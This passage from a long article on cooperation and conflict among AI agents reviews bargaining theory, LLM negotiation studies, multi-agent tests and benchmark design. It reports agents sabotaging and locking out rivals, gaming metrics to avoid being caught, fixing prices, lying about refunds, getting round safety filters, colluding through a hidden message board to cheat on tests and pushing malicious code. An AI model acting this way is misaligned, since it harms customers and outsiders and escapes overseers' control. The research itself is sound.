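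The method also assumes that agents know each other's rewards and that the owners can list the acceptable welfare functions in advance. If rewards are private, the Stravinsky fan could claim to value the Stravinsky concert at 20 instead of 2, and that concert would then have the highest sum of reported rewards.

### Making failure cheaper

Another approach leaves the division unsettled and reduces what the players lose if they fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army:

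| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each delegate whatever the other does, so both will raise one. They then face the four cells at the top left, where they go to war if both demand the desert. The countries could instead tell their delegates to use only the unarmed actions, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it gave each side −3. The delegates then face the same choice as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert unarmed, and each country's actual payoff is 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are unchanged.

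This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change of instructions that certainly leaves every player at least as well off as before. The gain depends on how the delegates would have played under the old instructions. In the equilibrium where each makes a demand a quarter of the time, war breaks out in one game out of 16 on average, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the delegates would never have fought, the countries' payoffs stay the same.

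The argument assumes that removing options that are always worse does not change how the delegates play, and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. The instructions must also be visible and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The countries don't need to agree on what would have happened without the deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that in Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve. No fixed settlement will then seem like an improvement to both.

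Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method has the players first play a "token" game with no direct consequences, and commit to actions and payments that depend on its result. In one version of Chicken, the method turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2, the winner still gets 5, the loser gets 3 instead of 1, and each driver gets 4 instead of 3 if both swerve. The drivers' incentives stay the same because each player's payoffs have only been rescaled and shifted. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games.

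### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

Players may disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the concert game, the owners could agree to replace every missed meeting with some joint outing, while their agents bargain as if missing each other were still worth 0. But the Bach fan would want the outing to be Bach and the Stravinsky fan would want Stravinsky, which is the same dispute they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can accept whichever improvement the other demands, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. If the Stravinsky fan accepts Bach, the Bach fan gets 2 and the Stravinsky fan gets 1, instead of both getting nothing. This is a good reply for a player who mainly fears a breakdown, but it doesn't help if both players insist on their own preference.

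A more serious worry is that making conflict less harmful will encourage larger demands. If the countries choose their delegates after making the deal, each does best to appoint someone who always demands the desert, since the actual payoff from a clash is now 1. This does little harm between the two countries, because both get 1. But such a delegate may cause a war if they later face a country outside the deal.

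The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests joining only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made if you had not joined. Checking this requires evidence about a situation that never arose. An agent's code might provide such evidence, but a human negotiator could hardly do so.

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause the conflicts that these deals are supposed to soften. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same.

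Finally, the original theory compares the deal only with letting the delegates play the original game, so it doesn't show that a country should prefer the deal to some other instruction, such as always demanding the desert. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses players who do estimate probabilities. Its agents bargain as they otherwise would, then "renegotiate" to a better result if the first is inefficient. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents with suitable beliefs about those who refuse to take part would each choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

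*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that language models can follow such instructions when responding to threats. Suppose someone threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the market. The owner could tell its agent to respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to the threat of advertisements. The threatener has as much leverage as before, but if the agent refuses and the threatener burns the money, the owner is unharmed.

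In 101 scenarios, simply prompting a model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did using separate prompts to detect the substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation. Using separate prompts also had the fewest side effects. These tests measured only how the threatened agent responded. For the scheme to work, the threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and choose to threaten to burn money instead.

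### Bargaining between language models

In recent experiments, language models have failed to divide gains well, but only some of these failures resemble those that Stastny and colleagues found. None of the experiments below deliberately pairs models trained on different welfare functions, which would be the closest analogue of their 2021 test.

Models often reach a deal easily, but the deals may be poor. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers, whereas agents built to maximise their gains often refused. In the 160 trading tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached an approximately Pareto-optimal contract 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time. Only 8.5% of Claude's results and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and reasonably equal, by a test based on the product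 of the two sides' gains.

An appeal to fairness can produce a poor deal. In the negotiations studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents had different projects, so an unequal division could have produced a better joint outcome. They agreed on an equal split too quickly, without finding out what each of them needed.

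In Bach or Stravinsky, models sometimes coordinate on a cue unrelated to fairness. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models in a version with opera and football. In one mode of play, 11 of 12 pairings mostly or always chose opera, the first player's favourite, whichever model was in that seat. Opera was also listed first, so the models may have been following that order. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found the opposite problem in self-play, where some models did worse than the Nash benchmark. Identical agents tend to reason alike, and if both pick their own favourite, they fail to coordinate.

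Agents also sometimes fail to reach any agreement. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B negotiate how to divide road space between self-driving and human-driven cars. The agents failed to agree within five rounds in 330 of 1,080 trials. Agreement was generally more common when at least one agent was told to consider both groups' needs than when both were told to maximise their own share. In every failed negotiation, at least one agent responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its demand, compared with 2.7% of successful negotiations. This resembles the spiral of punishment in the Coin Game, but Zhou and colleagues caution that they have shown only an association between raised demands and failure.

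Agreement may also depend on who built the models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that the models it tested, which are now old, generally closed more deals with models from the same series than with models from different series. GPT-4o, for example, did so in four of five markets. Models from the same series may treat similar prices as reasonable, but differences in negotiating style could also explain the pattern.

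Agents can fail to reach an agreement without disputing what is fair. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play the representatives of three groups, one of whom chose a plan for all three to vote on. If anyone voted no, everyone got a fallback payoff. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, yet the representatives agreed on one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When the proposer could see how many groups gained under each plan, they did so in 31 of 60, about what choosing at random would achieve. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, so the failures came from the proposer's choice of plan and not from disagreement among the voters about how to share the gains.

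## Conflicting goals among language model agents

Unlike the negotiating models in the last section, agents in a workplace may be unaware that someone else wants something different. If two people in a company give two agents instructions that can't both be carried out, each agent may see only that something keeps undoing its work.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, staged such a conflict in an experiment described in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of one model, working on a shared server, each had to move the same Python program to a different programming language. Initially, none had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

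Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the server and passed off their own software as a rival's. An episode could end in four ways:

- by force, when one agent cut off the others' access;
- by passivity, when all agents but one refused to carry on;
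- by truce, when all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict;
- with no settlement.

With Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at its release in June 2026, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most episodes settled within two hours.

The agents' situation resembled a three-player game of Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent's goal called for a different language, and all of them failed as long as control of the server kept passing between them. Unlike players in that game, the agents could wreck each other's work and could also ask which language to use.

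Anthropic didn't tell the agents to compete, and the episodes were tests rather than training, so the conflict arose differently from the greed that reinforcement learning produced in Piche and colleagues' models. The agents' three instructions couldn't all be carried out, which made some conflict unavoidable. Because the agents had no information about one another, each at first saw only unexplained damage and interpreted it as an attack. The conflict then continued because the agents persisted. Anthropic notes that models can now work for longer partly because they get past obstacles without help, and here the obstacle was another agent doing the same thing. One Mythos Preview agent described locking the others out as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but also considered whether an endless conflict would be worse.

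Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found similar rigidity in other simulated workplaces. Agents with fixed roles kept following outdated instructions when they should have stopped to ask. They did worst when their assignments were moderately ambiguous. Agents with clear assignments could comply, and agents with very vague ones worked out their own arrangement.

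### How far capability helped

In the episodes that went well, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent. They left messages, often with an apology, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure measures only how episodes ended. Mythos models often locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. A more capable agent can win such a fight sooner. On a real server, the damage done during the fight would matter even if the agents later apologised.

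When agents agree to a truce, they can also settle a question that was for their users to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning not to be caught "metric shopping". The other two agents lost, conceded, and gave up the tasks they had been set. Choosing measures this way is the problem described in the previous section, where each player could find a principle that supported its favourite concert.

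The newer models differ from the older ones in alignment training as well as capability, so capability alone may not explain the improvement. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally follow from intelligence, or from aligning each agent individually. Its experiments with shared goals give this some support. When teams of agents built a text-based fantasy game, those using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made clashing changes, most of which never got into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes.

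Capability seems to have helped more when agents had to pool information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

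### Price-fixing and the people who pay for it

In a Bertrand pricing game, sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest seller. If the sellers compete, they undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in such a game, with identical wholesale prices, and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

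Repetition can make such an agreement stable. Suppose n sellers divide a profit of M equally in each round. A seller that undercuts the others takes all of M once, after which competition removes the profit for good. Keeping to the agreement is worth M/(n(1 − γ)) and breaking it is worth M, so the agreement holds if

γ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a discount factor of about 0.67 to sustain collusion, and eight need 0.875. Collusion should therefore be harder in larger groups, but Anthropic doesn't report a group size at which collusion stopped.

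Without a private channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. A seller that expects its rivals to match every cut has little to gain from cutting, so prices can stay high without any agreement. The telling sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost, since matching prices alone can also result from fierce competition. In their own simulations, Huang and colleagues found that sellers without a channel could drift into strategies that kept prices well above cost. Warning the agents not to collude was often not enough when nothing in the market enforced the warning.

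From the sellers' point of view, this is successful cooperation that escapes a social dilemma, but it comes at the buyers' expense. Suppose a bottle costs the sellers $1.50 and 100 people would buy one at that price. If the sellers agree to charge $2.15 and 80 people still buy, the sellers gain $52 and those 80 buyers lose $52. The other 20 go without a drink they valued at more than it cost to supply, and nobody gains what they lose. A measure of social welfare that counts only the agents would therefore rise even though total welfare, including the buyers', has fallen.

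Most of the remedies in earlier sections, including summed rewards, contracts and opponent shaping, can also help agents form a cartel, because they can help agents reach outcomes that are better for the agents themselves. A designer who wants cooperation in a market therefore has to decide whose payoffs to count.

### Identical models making the same choice

Copies of a model tend to do the same thing when their prompts and surroundings are similar. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents that could write fiction about anything repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

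This similarity is harmless when agents choose story titles, but it causes problems when they share a job queue. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A more varied group might have done the same, because each agent gains by asking more often at the others' expense, but some of its agents might have held back.

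Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of flooding a shared queue. If they decide independently, about ten will do it, and rarely more than 20. If they all reason alike, usually none will, but one time in ten all 100 will. The average is the same in both groups, and so is the result of testing one agent alone, but the second group is much more likely to bring the system down.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Acting alike didn't have to hurt them. If two agents are certain to make the same choice, the first section's table leaves only two possible results: 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. This looks like a reason to cooperate, though decision theorists disagree about whether it is a good one. Similarity also helps in the stag hunt,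 where players need to match. It does the most harm where they need to spread out, as in a queue.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that models have behaved more consistently as they have become more capable. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview generally act the same way even when testers reword a situation. This consistency is good for a customer with one agent, but it makes thousands of agents more likely to make mistakes at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test copies did, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models.

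### Business training and behaviour towards rivals

Vending-Bench, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, gives models more ways to treat rivals well or badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests, the prompt used for Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down less profitable agents.

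Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, though the model still fixed prices, less often than its predecessors.

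Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid honest ones about twice as much. These are the final balances in the single-player version, at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

The gap is almost $8,000 at maximum effort but only about $2,200 at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's very long reasoning filled its working memory and made it lose track of earlier events, so the missing training probably explains only part of the gap. Winning may not require misconduct. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), but that description comes from Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI,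 the maker of GPT-5.5.

Opus 4.8 behaved better, but when it turned down a chance to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. An agent that refuses to collude in order to avoid punishment may collude when it doesn't expect to be punished.

Fable 5, which Anthropic released twelve days after Opus 4.8, fixed prices too. It initiated every cartel in the five Arena runs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs calls this striking but cautions that five runs are few. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later fixed prices anyway, reasoning that an agreement could pass as market stabilisation.

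According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are the same model with different safeguards. So the same model ended 98% of the migration conflicts in a truce and initiated every cartel in those five runs. Both results may come from a readiness to make deals with rivals, which can settle a fight between three agents over a server but can also lead agents to collude at their customers' expense.

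In July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), the round began with all three models buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Andon Labs says Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If the three sellers split sales equally at $2.15, each would earn about 22 cents for every bottle sold in the market, while a seller that took all the sales at $2.14 would earn 64 cents.

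TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. Opus 5 still finished behind Sol: TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Several news reports cite $11,182, which is Opus 5's average from the single-player version.

Days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had described the model as the company's most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit. The two findings are compatible because the audit uses another model to probe the one under test in simulated scenarios, and system cards contain few tests of how a model treats its rivals.

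### What team, relative and competitive training reward

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* compares the hazards of three ways to train agents in groups. In team training, agents succeed or fail together. In relative-performance training, agents work on the same task, but each one's reward depends on how much it seems to have contributed. In competitive training, each agent tries to do well for itself, for example by making money.

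The stag hunt shows how the agents' incentives differ. As a simplification, a team-trained agent receives the sum of both payoffs, an agent trained on relative performance receives its own payoff minus the other's, and a competitively trained agent receives only its own payoff.

| Agent's choice | Other's choice | Team | Relative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 3 | −3 | 0 |
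| Hare | Stag | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hare | Hare | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Under competitive rewards, hunting stag is still the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 3/4 likely to hunt stag too. Team rewards lower that threshold to 3/8. Relative rewards make the game zero-sum, and hare becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Hunting stag together is then no longer an equilibrium, although it would still get both agents more food.

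Team rewards look best in the table, but it includes only the two hunters. Agents that learn to put the group first may abandon their own assignments when the group pursues a different goal, even a harmful one. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part in a real incident described below. Anderson adds that such training rewards brief messages between agents, which may become hard for people to read.

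Anderson predicts that relative-performance training will lead agents to free-ride, claim credit falsely, and hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. The predictions are reasonable, but he cites no model that learned these habits this way. The best evidence on competitive training, from Opus 4.7, is imperfect. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training, but Andon Labs still found price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways.

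The Arena can give agents an incentive to earn more than their rivals, rather than just to earn more. If only the most profitable agents survive, which was the threat in the Mythos Preview prompt, a cartel that every agent honours doesn't help any of them survive, because it raises all profits and leaves the ranking unchanged. An agent gains most by getting the others to agree to a high price and then undercutting them, as Sol did. Some of the betrayals may therefore result from the rules of the contest as much as from the models' training.

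Another language model can monitor agents for misconduct during training and penalise it. Anderson objects that, as long as misconduct still benefits agents, they will be under pressure to make it subtler or to collude in hiding it from the monitor.

### From staged conflicts to real ones

Models often detect that they're in a simulation, which could bias these results in either direction. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that price-fixing was acceptable because the simulation allowed it, and sometimes declined because the simulation might penalize it. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Opus 4.8 correctly distinguished real records of its use from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time.

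In the migration experiment, Anthropic deliberately gave the agents clashing instructions and enough control over the server to shut one another out. The results therefore show what these models do once such a conflict exists, but not how often one will arise. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details of that case.

Some evidence suggests that models show the same persistence in actual use. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, all aimed at completing the user's task. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 per million. This rate doesn't measure how often another agent was involved.

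The best-documented real cases involve collusion rather than conflict. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how a group of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Anderson, the agents were trying to get the answers to their own cybersecurity tests. Although they were supposed to work separately, they set up a hidden message board, shared methods and began calling themselves a "swarm". Some justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually built another.

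A day before OpenAI's talk, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar case from its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code and had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

Both cases began in tests but affected people outside them, so they are stronger evidence than any simulation that cooperation between agents can harm outsiders. They are less informative about ordinary deployment, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests and was using models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. It's also unclear how much the agents influenced one another to misbehave. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so most of the agents may have been trying to cheat before they met.

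## Choosing the partners and measures for a test

A model's performance in Vending-Bench Arena depends partly on which rivals Andon Labs chooses for it. The same is true of any mixed-motive test, and the choice of partners can even determine which agent ranks first.

Suppose we test three agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with three kinds of partner. One always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat and one always defects. With the payoffs from the first section, the agents earn these totals:

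| Agent tested | Against a cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Constant cooperation | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If 60% of the partners are unconditional cooperators, 20% play tit-for-tat and 20% defect, constant defection averages 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 34.8, tit-for-tat averages 25.8 and constant cooperation averages 24. If instead 60% play tit-for-tat and 20% always cooperate, constant defection falls to 20.4 and drops from first place to last, while the other two averages stay the same. With defectors fixed at 20%, constant defection ranks first when unconditional cooperators make up more than 35% of the partners and last when they make up less than 30%.

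A badly chosen population can also hide a difference between agents. If the population has no defectors, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation both average 30, although only tit-for-tat limits its losses against a defector.

No mix of partners is neutral. A designer who knows which partners an agent will meet in use can test it with the same mix. Otherwise it's safer to publish the result against each kind of partner, so that readers can apply their own weights. Readers can work out the ranking for any mix from the table above, but not from the figure of 34.8.

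### What each measure hides

So far we have counted only the tested agent's own payoff. The next table adds three measures for the population with 60% unconditional cooperators. The sum of both players' payoffs measures social welfare, the average gap between their payoffs measures inequality, and the agent's payoff against a defector is a simple measure of its resistance to exploitation.

| Agent tested | Own payoff | Sum of payoffs | Average gap | Own payoff against a defector |
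|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | 34.8 | 38.6 | 31 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25.8 | 52.6 | 1 | 9 |
| Constant cooperation | 24 | 58 | 10 | 0 |

An agent's own payoff measures what its owner would gain from using it, but not who loses as a result. An agent that always defects, for example, earns 34.8 while its partners average 3.8.

The sum of both agents' payoffs shows that loss, but it can also reward an agent for being exploited, as happened when agents gave each other's payoffs partial weight. A constant cooperator and a defector earn 50 in total, while tit-for-tat and a defector earn only 23, so tit-for-tat scores lower because it protects itself.

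Tit-for-tat does best on equality, but equality doesn't measure how much the players earn. Two constant defectors are perfectly equal with 10 each. Resistance to exploitation ignores missed gains from cooperation. Constant defection gets the top score because it never risks cooperating, yet it earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player, when cooperating would have earned it 30. A constant defector is also a weak test of resistance, because an agent that holds out against one may still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it, as independent learners did against the shapers described earlier.

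Which agent is best depends on how much weight each measure gets, which in turn depends on the standards of fairness discussed earlier. A tester can leave that choice to readers by publishing both players' payoffs for every game, so that readers can calculate all four measures. Readers will still miss any harm to people outside the game, such as a cartel's customers, unless the tester records that too.

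### Testing agents as a majority and as a minority

Melting Pot, a benchmark that Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests reinforcement learning agents with partners they did not train with. The agents under test are called focal agents, and their partners are called background agents. The benchmark separates the background agents from the rules of the simulated world, called the substrate. According to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), Melting Pot has dozens of substrates, all of them grid worlds that agents see as pixels.

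In "resident" mode, several copies of the focal agent form the majority, alongside a few background agents. In "visitor" mode, the focal agent joins a group made up mostly of background agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that visitor mode tests whether an agent can recognise a group's customs and adapt to them, while resident mode tests whether the focal agents can keep cooperating among themselves even when a newcomer doesn't cooperate.

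The two modes can rank the same agents differently. Suppose five agents each play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. A defector visiting four unconditional cooperators averages 50 points per game. Four resident defectors with one cooperating visitor average 20, because each plays three of its four games against another defector. Tit-for-tat averages 30 in both cases, so it scores lower than a defector as a visitor but higher as a resident. The Commons Harvest test described earlier, in which five copies of an agent played with two greedy outsiders, tested the agent as a resident.

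In resident mode, most of an agent's partners are copies of itself, so a good result doesn't show that it can work with unfamiliar partners. Self-play has the same weakness.

### The Concordia contest

A contest for reinforcement learning agents used Melting Pot, and in 2024 the Concordia contest applied the same design to language models. Agents played in simulations written in ordinary language. Each agent described what it wanted to do, and a program called the game master worked out what happened. Smith and colleagues report on the contest, which had five kinds of setting:

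- a reality show whose contestants talk and then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt;
- friends choosing a pub, where each has a favourite and a pub may unexpectedly be closed;
- merchants haggling over the price of fruit;
- workers deciding whether to strike for higher pay, though anyone who keeps working still earns that day's wages;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

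The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared only the code that teams wrote around it. That code could give the agent a memory, do calculations or prompt the model with a series of questions before each action.

During development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios once a day. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new times, places, group sizes and background players. Each agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. As the calculations above show, own return is a risky measure of cooperation. To make it fair, the organisers tried to design most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone. They also included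 some uncooperative background players to see whether agents could avoid being exploited.

The average score was 0.426, but it varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers called the "rational agent".

Agents that averaged 0.426 may still have earned at least half of what they could have. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, possible payoffs run from 0 to 50. With 50 counted as 1, mutual cooperation in every round scores 0.6, and the best response to a constant defector scores only 0.2. If the contest's maximum scores also did not depend on how the partners behaved, no agent could have come near 1 in some scenarios.

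The organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed before the contest, so they couldn't have fitted the labels to the results. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But with only 14 scenarios, it is hard to separate the effects of several overlapping skills.

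In the game records, agents got distracted from the task, made selfish choices and lost track of their goals. Participants also often found that their agents' actions didn't match what the agents had said.

The contest also showed how much an entry's ranking depends on its partners. The five best entries from the first stage then played one another and the baseline. The first-stage leader finished last of the six by the contest's main rating system and fourth by three alternative methods. It picked a "personality" to counter whoever it was facing. This may have worked better with the organisers' background players than with rival entries, though Smith and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The winner had placed fourth in the first stage. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

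Two teams tried to take advantage of resident mode. One gave its agent a way to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and the other built an agent that switched strategy depending on whether it had found likely colluders. The agents came 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first stage, so the idea didn't work, but a more capable model might recognise its copies more reliably.

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. A contest without held-out scenarios would therefore have overstated how well these agents cooperate. The low scores may also partly reflect agents tuned too closely to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 was a small model even by 2024 standards and sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

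### Reasoning and messages as evidence

Payoffs and moves can't show why an agent cooperated. Suppose an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for nine rounds and defects in the tenth and last. It earns 32 points instead of the 30 it would have earned by always cooperating, and until the last round its moves are the same as a sincere cooperator's. The plan might appear in its reasoning as early as the first round.

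Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, therefore score three things separately: what an agent does, the reasons it gives for its decisions, and the messages it sends. They tested 11 language models and 50 people in 24 games, which range from one-shot choices between two players to games with hidden roles and private information. Each game had a silent version and a version with free conversation, and the payoffs were the same in both, so any difference in behaviour between versions comes from the talking. These are some of the average scores, out of 100, in the games with private information:

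| Player | Behaviour | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, which are built for extended reasoning, scored highest on reasoning but much lower on their messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". If the test had measured only behaviour, GPT-5 pro would have scored slightly above people, and the results would not have shown its weak messages.

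Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. Kuhn Poker, one of the games with private information, is a simple card game that is normally two-player and zero-sum. A player there has no reason to send helpful messages, so DeepSeek's score of 50 for its messages isn't clearly a failing. Xie and colleagues conclude that people are more consistent than models across the three scores, especially in games with private information. The human scores in Kuhn Poker were close together, at 72, 70 and 68, but the human averages in the table are further apart than those of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

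The language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored every player's reasoning, including its own. Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they used a different judge, though they accept that judges may share blind spots. They also point out that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. A written plan to betray a partner is useful evidence, but a model may still betray its partner without writing anything suspicious.

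### Changing the rewards in the same game

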